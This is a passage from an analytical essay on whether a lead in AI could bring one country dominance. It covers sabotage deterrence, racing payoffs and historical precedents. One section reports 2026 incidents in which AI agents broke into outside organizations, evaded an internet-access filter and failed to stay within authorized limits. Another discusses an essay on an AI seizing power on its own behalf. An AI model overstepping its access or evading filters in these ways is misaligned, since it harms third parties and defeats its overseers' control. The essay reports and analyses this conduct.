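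The leader in AI would have to guess how far it could push a rival without provoking a violent response. A government might tolerate many losses and then react violently to a small one that seemed to threaten its survival. AI might help the leader predict or influence its rival's decisions, but the rival could use its own AI to check for manipulation. Winter-Levy thinks countries have a very poor record of using sanctions, information campaigns and hacking to coerce nuclear powers on issues those powers care about.

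Outgrowing a rival economically could also weaken it, but more slowly. According to the essay on the second strike, Russia is vulnerable because it has almost no ability to compete in AI. It might keep its missiles while the rest of its power declined, and then collapse politically as the Soviet Union did. The essay argues that smaller nuclear powers would probably be even easier to overcome, but that the United States probably couldn't undermine China's deterrent, because China has its own AI industry. North Korea's survival shows that even an enormous economic gap doesn't guarantee collapse.

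Nuclear weapons protect some interests much better than others. Goldstein and Salib point out that American weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the invasion did not threaten the existence of the United States. A country far ahead in AI might win many such wars without invading another nuclear power. If China were that country, the United States might be unable to stop it from expanding in the South China Sea but could still deter an invasion of American territory.

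## What could stop a leader before it became dominant?

Countries that feared a leader in AI could act while it was still building its systems, before nuclear weapons were their only protection. They could put economic pressure on it, cut off its supplies, sabotage its AI projects or bomb its data centers. The leader might also slow itself down, as OpenAI and Anthropic did for a few weeks in 2026 after their AI systems broke into other organizations' computers.

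### Trade pressure and supply cutoffs

The mildest response would be for other countries to form a coalition. They could refuse to buy the leader's AI, pool their own chips and researchers, or demand access to its models in exchange for trade. A coalition would also make military dominance harder because, as Katzke and Futerman point out, the leader would need an advantage over every plausible combination of armies and AI systems. But a boycott alone would probably achieve little. In Sytsma's simulations, limits on the leader's foreign sales rarely prevented a huge gap in income.

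Withholding supplies would do more damage. ASML builds its chipmaking machines in the Netherlands, most of the best chips come from factories in Taiwan, and China refines most of the world's rare earths, metals that makers of chip equipment and weapons need. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, describe the supply chains for the best AI hardware as so fragile that powerful states could block them for months or years. In October 2025, China showed how a government might use this leverage by announcing licensing rules for foreign products containing even small amounts of its rare earths, then suspending them within weeks as part of a trade truce with the United States.

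A cutoff of chip deliveries mainly affects chips that the leader doesn't have yet. If its stock would otherwise have grown 3.3-fold a year, the recent rate, it would have about 55 percent of the chips it had expected after six months without deliveries, and about 30 percent after a year. That would badly hurt a country whose lead depended on building more data centers, but it would do much less to stop an intelligence explosion that ran for a few months on chips already in place.

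Rivals might prefer to steal the leader's models. Katzke and Futerman argue that the leader can't pull far ahead if spies can get in, but that keeping them out gives rivals more reason to attack.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) claim that if any state made an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI, its rivals would respond with preventive sabotage. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. If each superpower expects its rival to sabotage any project that threatens the rival's survival, neither has much to gain from starting one.

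Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is only loosely comparable to nuclear deterrence, because it threatens to disrupt an AI project before the project succeeds rather than retaliate afterward. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. The saboteur does not need an arsenal that can survive a first strike, and the threat can work even if nobody can prove who carried out the sabotage.

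Sabotage would escalate in steps, giving the target chances to back down:

1. covert sabotage, such as secretly corrupting a model during training;
2. open cyberattacks on the project;
3. physical attacks on data centers;
4. wider hostilities that threaten things unrelated to AI.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says a world of such threats could be the default. It cites as precedents the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear program and later cyberattacks on the programs of Iran and North Korea. The threats can keep the peace only if each side can see what the other is doing and sabotage it.

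Hendrycks and Khoja add that governments should discuss their red lines, meaning the steps that would provoke sabotage, and avoid protecting their projects so heavily that rivals panic. The main red line they suggest is AI research that runs without human help. They also propose inspections of data centers and ways to verify where chips are. A secret, heavily guarded "Manhattan Project" would go against most of these proposals, and Hendrycks and colleagues warn that it would invite attack.

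### Would sabotage work?

Critics doubt that a rival would recognize the danger in time. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that this is harder than the inventors of MAIM acknowledge. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute that wants to prevent the development of superintelligence, observes that even developers can't predict how good their next model will be at finding software flaws. Developers can also improve a model considerably after its initial training, and a foreign government would have to judge all this from outside.

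The red line is also vague because automation advances gradually. By Anthropic's count, AI was already doing 26 percent of the company's research with little supervision by August 2026. A rival that waited for 100 percent might act too late, but attacking at 26 percent would mean starting a conflict over something that other AI companies also do. Wildeford similarly argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that MAIM lacks the clear red lines and visibility that made nuclear deterrence effective.

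Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues hope the threat of sabotage would persuade rivals to accept them. MIRI considers this circular, because a government needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat, and needs a believable threat to get inspections.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that automated research would probably take months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to respond. They also argue that deterrence can work without precise red lines. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack could lead to a nuclear response, without saying exactly how destructive, and no enemy has taken down the US power grid. But everyone would notice a national blackout, whereas a rival might not know that a company had automated its research. A country may be more cautious if it doesn't know how it would be punished, but a rival that can't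 tell whether anyone has crossed the line may attack the wrong target or not respond at all.

Disabling the leader's computers may be difficult too. Large data centers are easy to find, and their heat makes them hard to hide underground. But MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. AI chips vary in design and belong to different operators, who could cut the power once they noticed an attack. If a saboteur corrupted a model, its developer could restore a saved version.

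If the leader could still buy chips at the recent rate of growth, it would recover from losing 11 percent of its chips in about five weeks and from losing half in about seven months. Seven months is within the range of estimates for the American lead over China, so one large attack could erase most or all of that lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, expect sabotage to slow AI development but not to halt it for good, because better algorithms and chips would eventually let developers do the same work with less hardware.

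MIRI doubts that a delay would deter a government that hoped to dominate the world. Iskander Rehman and his colleagues at RAND similarly argue that a government loses about as much by giving up a project as by having it sabotaged, so it might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that threats would still slow the project by forcing the government to spend heavily on protection, and would reveal how determined it was. This claim is weaker than saying that MAIM would prevent superintelligence, but a delay may be enough to prevent dominance. Rivals only have to slow the leader until they catch up, provided the leader can't slow them just as much.

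The greatest danger is escalation. As security improved, hacking and covert sabotage might stop working, leaving only missiles. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine a government bombing a data center because it wrongly believes its rival is training a powerful model there. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that such dangers come from the race to superintelligence itself, and that MAIM would make them more manageable. That is a good answer if governments would consider attacking anyway, but if they wouldn't, MAIM might encourage attacks by treating them as self-defense.

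Other proposals are meant to make the response more predictable. MIRI would draw the red line earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering them in large data centers. Outsiders can observe these steps more easily, but the earlier line would delay some of AI's benefits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would allow narrowly targeted airstrikes on forbidden projects as a last resort.

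A country could also prepare to live with a rival's lead. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making the AI ecosystem more resilient, and Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. RAND has also suggested that a country that lost the race to advanced AI could pull ahead later if it were better at withstanding AI accidents. Such preparation would not help a country that the leader had already disarmed, but it might help if the leader's advantage were smaller or temporary.

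### Does racing create the danger it is meant to avoid?

Supporters of an AI race assume that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman accept this premise for the sake of argument and assume that governments know about the advantage. They argue that China or Russia would then see an American project as a threat to its survival and might risk a limited attack to stop it.

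Katzke and Futerman find a problem with each of three ways the United States could avoid this danger. If its rivals didn't understand what superintelligence could do, there would be no race to win. If it tried to keep the project secret, the energy use, construction and movement of researchers would probably reveal it. If its rivals held back because they expected to win, the race would be so close that the United States would have no time to spare for safety.

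Even without a war, the winner would have to control a system that could defeat every army on Earth. The winner would also have to keep the few people in charge of that system from taking over the country. Katzke and Futerman conclude that a successful American project might destroy the democracy it was supposed to protect.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also accept the case for racing at first, then question whether the winner would become dominant. To dominate, a country might need to be many generations of AI ahead of its rivals, who could catch up through theft or slow it down through sabotage. The table shows how these arguments change the payoff to one country. In the first three rows, only the order of the numbers matters.

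| View of the race | Both hold back | Only this country races | Both race | Only the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct it | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After they add the risks of racing | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After they question whether the winner would dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The last row follows Katzke and Futerman's text, because their printed table appears to swap the two payoffs for one-sided racing.

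In the first row, racing pays better whatever the rival does. In the third, it pays better if the rival races and equally well if the rival doesn't, so the payoffs alone still give no reason to hold back. *Against racing to AGI* therefore depends on its claim that racing makes the rival more likely to race. If the third row's numbers are treated as actual values, and the rival has an 80 percent chance of holding back when this country does but only a 20 percent chance when it races, holding back is worth 2.4 and racing 1.4. If the rival had an 80 percent chance of holding back in either case, racing would be worth 2.6, slightly more than holding back.

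In a trust dilemma, both countries prefer mutual restraint, but each will race if it expects the other to. With Katzke and Futerman's numbers, a country should hold back if it sees more than an 11 percent chance that its rival will too. They say their analysis would hold even if states preferred mutual restraint only slightly, but such states would need far more trust. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, the threshold would rise from 11 to 50 percent.

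Supporters of racing can reply that holding back might be the greater risk. Katzke and Futerman, who argue against racing, give an example that supports this reply. In it, the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, but a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. A government that considered Chinese dominance as bad as losing control would choose to build. Supporters also argue that researchers need more capable systems to learn how to control them, and that a comfortable lead would give the winner time to be careful.

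The example leaves out the danger of war, however. If building superintelligence also carried an 11 percent chance of an equally disastrous war, the two choices would be about equally risky. An agreement that halved the chance of a Chinese project would have a similar effect. The choice also depends heavily on what China would do if the United States held back. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) find that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. That weakens the case for the United States to race, though China could change course before the United States could detect it.

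*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a formal model to explain why governments might race anyway. In a nuclear standoff, a first strike pays only if the value of winning exceeds

(*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π

Here π is the chance of destroying the enemy's arsenal, *D* is the damage from retaliation and *I* is the expense of the attempt. If *D* is 1,000 and *I* is 10, a strike is worthwhile only if winning is worth more than 122 when the chance of success is 90 percent, or more than 9,100 when it is 10 percent. A reliable nuclear deterrent therefore makes waiting attractive. Waiting offers no such safety in the model's AGI race, because the winner either dominates the loser completely or loses control of its AI and ruins both. This result assumes complete dominance. A follower that could still retaliate, or sabotage the leader in time, would have less reason to rush.

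### Why sudden gains are more dangerous

A follower has more reason to attack if it expects to lose its position suddenly. Suppose two countries are competing over something worth 100 points. The follower can now expect to keep 45 without fighting, while a war would leave it with 30. It should wait if it expects AI to reduce its share to 40 next year, but fight now if it expects a drop to 5. The leader could promise to leave the follower more, but nothing would force the leader to keep that promise once it was dominant.

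A gradual decline gives the follower options besides attacking. It can copy the leader's technology, find allies or bargain while it is still strong enough to matter. The leader's slow rise also gives the follower more time to attack, though less reason to. War is still a danger, and Rendall and colleagues note that scholars since Thucydides have considered uneven growth a cause of it.

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine whether the United States could convince its rivals that it would never use AI to threaten their survival. Presidents often make promises more believable by making them in public, since breaking a public promise is embarrassing. But a dominant country would have little to fear from embarrassment, and American voters might not punish a president who broke a promise to China. The country's intentions could also change if new leaders took office or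 the prospect of dominance tempted the existing ones.

The United States might not need to convince its rivals completely that it would not use AI dominance to destroy them. Patell and Guest note that a rival may also doubt that AI can make any country dominant, or that the United States is about to become dominant. If China put the chance of each of these three things at 50 percent, assuming the earlier ones were true, it would see a 12.5 percent chance of being destroyed. Measures that cut the last probability to 20 percent would reduce that chance to 5 percent. One proposed measure is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern how AI models behave.

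The United States might also have to reassure rivals that its companies' AI projects are purely private. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military analysts treated Google DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo as evidence of American state power. According to Gizmodo (October 2026), President Trump has since appointed his director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force". The appointment will make Beijing harder to persuade.

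### When the leader slows itself down

A country must control its AI before it can use it to dominate others. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that an intelligence explosion, which supporters of an AI race expect to create a decisive lead, would also make loss of control more likely. If AI progress doubled in speed, researchers would have half as long to study each generation before the next. Developers would have to be willing to stop when they no longer knew how to handle their systems safely.

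Events in 2026 showed that a leading developer could pause its own work, at least briefly. In July, OpenAI agents in a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's independent investigation (August 2026) found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI described a two-week pause in training models for release and a longer delay to its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. It restarted that run on August 28.

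Anadolu Agency (July 2026) reported that Anthropic's models had breached three real organizations during badly configured tests. The company announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had stopped outside hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI went further in September, when it stopped a training run and announced a broad pause in training and testing its most capable models with tools. An agent in that run had evaded a filter on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot, according to Press Trust of India (September 2026). Reuters (September 2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized limits in internal tests.

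These pauses show that loss of control can slow a leader well before superintelligence. The United States does not seem to have lost its lead because of them. In late September, after the summer's pauses, Anthropic's best model was still well ahead of the best Chinese open-weight model on Artificial Analysis's index. A two-week pause is short compared with a national lead of several months, but it is more than a quarter of the seven weeks that the median American leader stays in first place. A company that pauses therefore risks more from its domestic competitors than the country does from China, so it is hard for a company to pause for long on its own.

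In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. ANI (September 2026) reported that Anthropic committed to using the evaluators and that OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match this. Neither promise limits how fast a company can develop AI. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, whose company had delayed a model over safety and security concerns, suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat (September 2026).

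The White House has shown little interest in slowing down. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" At the end of September, Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but NDTV Profit (September 2026) described it as voluntary and legally unenforceable.

Public opposition could put more pressure on the companies. KSAT (October 2026) reported that industry insiders, including recently departed employees, had warned New York's city council about the risks of AI. Residents and local officials can delay the data centers and power lines that AI research needs, though local governments can't set the pace of the research itself. Such delays would slow a leader most if it depended on building more hardware. They would also restrain the United States more than China, whose government can more easily override local objections.

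Talks between the United States and China could reduce the pressure to race. On September 25, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). If an American AI system broke into a Chinese company, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Beijing might mistake the accident for sabotage and respond in kind. The channel could help prevent that.

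A limit on superintelligence would require much more, because each side would want to verify that the other was complying. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about verification because they expect a superintelligence project to look very different from civilian AI. MIRI's account of AI development suggests the two would look similar, since a model that improves at ordinary programming probably also improves at AI research. Inspectors would need access to a company's own records of how it used its chips, because counting the chips would not reveal whether they were serving customers or automating the company's research.

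## Have technological leads brought dominance before?

Technological leads have often let one state dominate another, but mostly when the weaker state was far behind and could not strike the stronger one's homeland. Between great powers of similar strength, leads have usually shrunk before the leading state could turn them into lasting control. The table compares five cases.

| Case | Size of the lead | How long it lasted | What it won | What ended it |
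|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain in the Industrial Revolution | In 1860, about three times as much industry per person as France or the United States | About a century | Markets and an empire, but no control over other great powers | The United States and Germany industrialized |
| Spain in Mexico and Peru | Steel, horses, guns and ocean-going ships against states without iron | About three centuries | Rule over two empires | Spain's own colonists broke away |
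| The US nuclear monopoly | The only atomic bombs in the world, but very few of them | Four years | Little that historians can trace to the bomb | The Soviet test of 1949 |
| The 1991 Gulf War | One or two decades in weapons, and much better training | Iraq never caught up | The liberation of Kuwait | The coalition stopped fighting |
| US weapons compared with China's | About a decade in stealth fighters | Decades, though it is shrinking | Freedom to operate near China's coast | Chinese missiles and research are eroding it |

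### Britain and its imitators

In the 1780s, France produced twice as much pig iron as Britain. By the late 1820s, Britain produced three times as much as France, according to Modern History Sourcebook's *Tables Illustrating the Spread of Industrialization*. Macmillan's *The Industrial Revolution and the Global Divide* shows Britain's share of world manufacturing rising from 1.9 percent in 1750 to 22.9 percent in 1880. League of Nations figures are higher, at 31.8 percent in 1870, probably because they include less handicraft work. Even then, Britain produced only about 9 percent of the world's total output, according to an estimate in Wikipedia's *List of countries by largest historical GDP*.

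Britain tried to keep its technology at home by banning skilled workers from emigrating until 1824 and restricting machinery exports until 1843. Samuel Slater left for the United States anyway in 1789, after memorizing how to build cotton-spinning machines. By 1900, the United States accounted for 23.6 percent of world manufacturing and Britain for 18.5 percent. Germany made about a quarter as much pig iron as Britain in the late 1870s and 90 percent as much by the early twentieth century.

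While Britain's industrial lead lasted, its value depended on the opponent. In the First Opium War (1839–1842), a small British force with a few steamships made China open its ports and give up Hong Kong, although China's economy was several times larger. But the lead gave Britain no such power over its European neighbors. Around 1870, when Britain's share of world manufacturing was near its peak, Britain did not stop Prussia from defeating France and uniting Germany.

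The gap between industrial and non-industrial regions lasted longer than Britain's lead over other industrial countries. Macmillan shows that Europe's share of world manufacturing rose from 23 to 62 percent between 1750 and 1900, while China's fell from 33 to 6 percent. China and India together still produced less than 9 percent of world output in the 1970s, according to *Share of the World's GDP, 1CE*. The Council of Economic Advisers notes that many developing countries have grown faster than the richest ones only in the last 25 years.

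### Cortés, Pizarro and their allies

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and 13 horses, and the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro entered the larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. In AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, Kokotajlo argues from these conquests that a small force can take over large parts of the world with technology and cunning better than its opponents' but "not that much better". He doubts that 500 local warriors with the same equipment could have conquered Mexico, so he gives much of the credit to the Spaniards' strategy, diplomacy and experience of earlier conquests.

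Historians give much more of the credit to the Spaniards' allies. In Oxford University Press' *Native conquistadors* (2021), the archaeologist David Carballo writes that the conquest would have been impossible without them. The most important were the Tlaxcaltecs, who had resisted the Aztecs for decades and supplied tens of thousands of warriors, local knowledge and a safe place to retreat. By Kokotajlo's own figures, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies at the final assault, so about 99 percent of his army was native. The historian Matthew Restall goes further and sees the conquest as "in many respects a civil war between natives", in the words of Publishers Weekly's review of his *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*.

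Disease also weakened both empires. Smallpox killed 5 to 8 million people in Mexico in 1519 and 1520, according to *Megadrought and Megadeath in 16th Century Mexico* (Acuna-Soto, Stahle and colleagues, 2002), or between a fifth and a third of the population if the common estimate of 25 million is right. *Towards a Comprehensive Definition of Pandemics and Strategies for Prevention* adds that smallpox killed Aztec leaders and reached the Incas before the Spaniards did. A reader of Kokotajlo's essay thought disease explained the conquests better than technology or strategy, and pointed out that Europeans failed until the late nineteenth century to conquer most of Africa, where people had immunity to the same diseases.

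Kokotajlo at first accepted part of this criticism and limited his claim to "times of chaos & disruption", but he withdrew the limit after reading three long histories. His best reply is the example of Afonso de Albuquerque, who had seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal by 1513 with about a thousand European soldiers at a time and no help from an epidemic. But Afonso's opponents also had cannons, and he captured ports rather than empires. In Mexico, smallpox killed the Spaniards' allies as well as their enemies, so it can't fully explain the Spanish victory. The epidemics of 1545 and 1576, which killed another 7 to 17 million people there, came after the conquest, so they can only have helped Spain keep what it had won.

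The technological gap was also wider than Kokotajlo suggests. The Aztecs and Incas had no iron, while people in Europe and Asia had been making iron weapons for more than 2,000 years. Afonso had a smaller lead, because his opponents had cannons, and he conquered less. The Spaniards also sometimes failed. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo guessed that six to twelve expeditions had wandered around the Americas and starved, though he noted that most had found no empire to conquer. The Mapuche of southern Chile learned to fight on horseback and stayed independent until the 1880s.

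In the same talk, Kokotajlo described a military takeover as "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". Each victory brings more allies, who help to win the next one. This is a better argument for AI-driven dominance than the comparison of steel with stone, because it doesn't require the leader to be stronger than everyone else combined. A country with the best AI might offer it to smaller states in return for help against a common rival.

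The conquests also took longer than the fall of the capitals suggests. The Spaniards needed another 40 years to secure Peru, and in Mexico they ruled through local elites for much longer. Carballo explains that native states expected a conqueror to collect taxes and leave local politics alone, as the Aztecs had done. The Tlaxcaltecs kept some autonomy, but they had helped found an empire that eventually ruled them directly. A government deciding whether to join an AI leader today would know this history and might not accept promises alone.

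### Four years with the only atomic bombs

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. For those four years, only the United States had atomic bombs, each able to destroy a city, and it had used two to help end World War II. If a technological lead could ever bring one great power quick dominance over another, this seems the most likely case.

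The American nuclear monopoly was much weaker than it looked. Declassified figures published by the historian David Alan Rosenberg show that the United States had only two bombs at the end of 1945, nine in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948. It stored them in pieces, and a team of 39 people needed more than two days to assemble one. In 1948, the Air Force had about 30 bombers able to carry them.

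American leaders won few Soviet concessions that they could clearly credit to the atomic bomb. Soviet troops left northern Iran in 1946 under diplomatic pressure, but historians have found no evidence of the nuclear ultimatum that President Truman later claimed to have sent. The United States could not secure free elections in Poland, prevent the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia in 1948, or persuade Stalin to accept its plan for international control of atomic energy. When Stalin blockaded West Berlin, Truman sent bombers to Britain as a signal, but none of them could carry atomic bombs. The western allies broke the blockade by flying in food and coal.

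A few people, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, wanted to threaten the Soviet Union with war before it had its own bomb. The American government had military reasons not to. In May 1949, a committee of American officers examined a plan to attack 70 Soviet cities. They expected it to kill up to 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent, but not to make the Soviet government surrender or stop its army from advancing into Western Europe. Even a victory would have left Europe in ruins. American leaders also had moral objections, and a 1950 policy paper for Truman rejected a surprise attack partly because many Americans would find it repugnant.

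The United States also misjudged how long its lead would last. In 1949, the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most likely get the atomic bomb in mid-1953, four years later than it did. Soviet scientists copied the American plutonium bomb from a detailed description provided by spies such as the physicist Klaus Fuchs. Mateusz uses the case to show that a breakthrough provokes rivals. Stalin already had a small nuclear program, but he made it an urgent national project after Hiroshima.

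People who expect AI to bring dominance can reply that bombs were slow to make, whereas a company can copy software immediately. Fast copying would solve the problem of having too few weapons, but having more weapons doesn't guarantee control over a rival. By 1953, the United States had more than 1,000 nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union had about 120, yet the United States did not attack. The US nuclear lead is therefore better evidence that a leader may choose not to use an advantage than that no advantage could be large enough to bring dominance.

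### Iraq in 1991

Aschenbrenner uses the Gulf War to argue that a technological lead can be decisive without looking miraculous. He predicts that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could give a country as great an advantage as the American-led coalition had over Iraq. The ground war lasted 100 hours, and by his figures the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

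Technology was only part of the reason for this result. The political scientist Stephen Biddle has argued that advanced weapons were so deadly because the Iraqis made serious mistakes, such as failing to dig in their tanks properly or post lookouts far enough forward. In simulations of one tank battle, American losses rose sharply when the Iraqis avoided these mistakes. A more skillful opponent with the same outdated weapons would still have lost, but would probably have inflicted more losses.

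The coalition had also turned its technological lead into weapons before the war began. It had thousands of modern tanks and aircraft, which had taken more than a decade to design and build, and Iraq let it spend over five months gathering them in Saudi Arabia. A country that had just developed superintelligence would have designs for new weapons but would still need to build them. Aschenbrenner's comparison holds only if the country could do so before its rivals caught up.

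The coalition achieved its aim of freeing Kuwait but left Saddam Hussein in power, where he stayed for 12 years. When the United States invaded Iraq in 2003, it took Baghdad in three weeks and then fought an insurgency for years. Mateusz lists Iraq with Vietnam and Afghanistan as a war in which a far stronger United States failed to get the government it wanted. That overstates the failure in Iraq, where the United States did remove Saddam for good, but all three wars show that defeating an army is much easier than controlling a country.

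### China's long pursuit

The Gulf War alarmed Chinese leaders, whose army used much the same kind of equipment as Iraq's. In 1996, when China fired missiles near Taiwan, the United States sent two aircraft carrier groups, and China had no good military response. China has spent three decades trying to close the gap by buying Russian aircraft, copying foreign designs, spying and doing its own research.

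China has taken longer to match American weapons than many people expected. Gilli and Gilli (2019) argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that weapons have become so complex that imitation no longer saves much time or money. They compare China with Germany before the First World War. Britain commissioned the battleship *Dreadnought* in 1906, and Germany had a comparable ship in service in 1909. The American F-22 stealth fighter entered service in 2005, and China's J-20 followed in 2017 without clearly matching it.

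Advanced military technology is hard to copy partly because even small defects matter. In The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), Gilli and Gilli note that even a 0.1 percent chance of engine failure is unacceptable in a fighter with one engine. If that were the risk on every flight, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 flights would be 63 percent. Much of the knowledge that prevents such failures is in the habits of experienced engineers, so spies cannot download it. Former defense secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors wrote that "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen", a line Gilli and Gilli quote in an article in War on the Rocks.

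Complexity may not be the only thing that held China back. The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth Seeking Military Technological Superiority* (2019) argues that export controls and intellectual property law also did, and that governments would not need nonproliferation treaties if weapons technology were hard enough to copy without them. China has also advanced unevenly. USCC's *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology* (2014 testimony) judged Chinese research too weak to build modern weapons except in a few areas such as missiles. Cheung's *The Chinese Defense Economy's Long March from Imitation to Innovation* (2010) had predicted that China would eventually join the top tier. In November 2025, China commissioned an aircraft carrier with electromagnetic catapults, eight years after the United States commissioned its first.

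Missiles matter more than the carrier, because they let China make the American fleet less useful without matching it. China built missiles that can hit ships far from its coast, so sending carriers near Taiwan would be much more dangerous now than in 1996. A follower only has to counter a fighter, even if Gilli and Gilli are right that copying one takes decades.

AI models seem easier to copy than jet engines, since Chinese companies have been matching American models within months. But the skill of training a frontier model is hard to write down, as is the skill of making advanced chips. If AI progress comes to depend mostly on chips, the American lead could last for many years, like the lead in jet engines, but it might also bring no more dominance than that lead did.

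### Which cases should count?

Forecasters often begin with a base rate, which is how often something has happened in a set of similar cases, called the reference class. Here the base rate depends almost entirely on which cases are included and what counts as dominance. None of the three rivalries between great powers in the table ended in dominance. Among the leads over much weaker opponents, Spain conquered its opponents and the coalition achieved a limited aim. Domination of the whole world, which Bostrom's definition requires, has never happened.

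These cases are also a poor sample because they are the famous ones. Writers on AI remember Cortés because he conquered an empire, but few mention Ethiopia, which used imported rifles to defeat an Italian army in 1896. The Soviet Union also fits the pattern for great powers less neatly. It fell far behind the United States in computing and consumer technology, then collapsed in 1991 without a war. However, technology was only one of the causes, the decline took decades, and Russia kept the nuclear weapons.

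The United States and China are near-equals today. Supporters of the dominance argument don't deny this, but they think AI could widen the gap until it resembles the one between Spain and the Aztecs. The historical record is no guide to how likely that is, but it does suggest how much the chance of dominance depends on it. Suppose, for illustration, that a lead brings dominance half of the time across a wide gap and 2 percent of the time between near-equals. Someone who saw a 5 percent chance of a wide gap would then put the chance of dominance at about 4 percent, while someone who saw a 50 percent chance would put it at 26 percent. These two people could agree about every historical case and still give estimates that differ sixfold, because they disagree about the intelligence explosion.

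Even the 50 percent is probably too high for China, because China has nuclear weapons and no country has ever conquered a nuclear-armed state. The Aztecs could not attack Seville, and Iraq could not destroy an American city.

### A lead unlike earlier ones

AI may fit neither group. With Britain's spinning machines and America's atomic bombs, people did the work of both improving the technology and copying it. If AI took over the inventing, a leader might extend its lead faster than any great power has before, and the years others took to copy those technologies would be a poor guide to how long catching up would take. But a follower a few months behind would have slightly older versions of the same technology, its own chips and a good idea of what was coming, whereas the Aztecs had never seen a horse or a gun before the Spanish arrived.

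The country with the technological lead might not be the one that conquers, either. Cortés sailed in defiance of the governor of Cuba, defeated the force sent to arrest him and recruited the survivors. Kokotajlo's essay is about an AI that starts with few resources and takes over on its own behalf. In that comparison, the AI corresponds to Cortés and the country that builds it to the governor.

Mateusz argues that no one has ever had the power to impose their values on the world without acting in morally unacceptable ways. His most extreme example is North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose few inhabitants use Stone Age technology and have driven off outsiders. The example is limited evidence because India protects the islanders and no modern army has tried to subdue them. It still shows that moral limits can make a huge technological advantage useless, although a less scrupulous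 leader would ignore those limits.

How strongly the lack of a precedent counts against dominance depends on whether the coming years will be like the past. Laplace's rule of succession, which assumes they will be, estimates the chance of something that has never happened by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. After about 500 years without world domination, it gives 1 in 502 for the next year, or about 1 percent for the next five. Some skeptics might treat this record as strong evidence against dominance, but anyone who expects an intelligence explosion rejects the rule's assumption. If the past is a poor guide, supporters of the dominance argument also can't use Cortés or the Gulf War as evidence of how often a lead in AI would succeed.

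History is more useful for judging individual steps in the argument. Rivals took about three years to match the *Dreadnought*, four to match the atomic bomb and at least 12 to match the F-22. The delay has varied widely with the technology and with how much the rival could steal. If AI made weapons development ten times as fast for both sides, those delays would shrink to between about four and 15 months. The leader would have to build its new weapons, deploy them and decide to use them within that time, while guessing how much of it was left, as the CIA did in 1949.

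## Can these scenarios be treated as forecasts?

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known attempt to put dates on the path to AI-driven dominance. It is a story about two fictional companies, the American OpenBrain and the Chinese DeepCent, whose race produces superintelligence by the end of 2027. Many of the story's dates have passed, so readers can compare its early chapters with what happened, but the events in its chapters about dominance are still in the future.

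### The path in *AI 2027*

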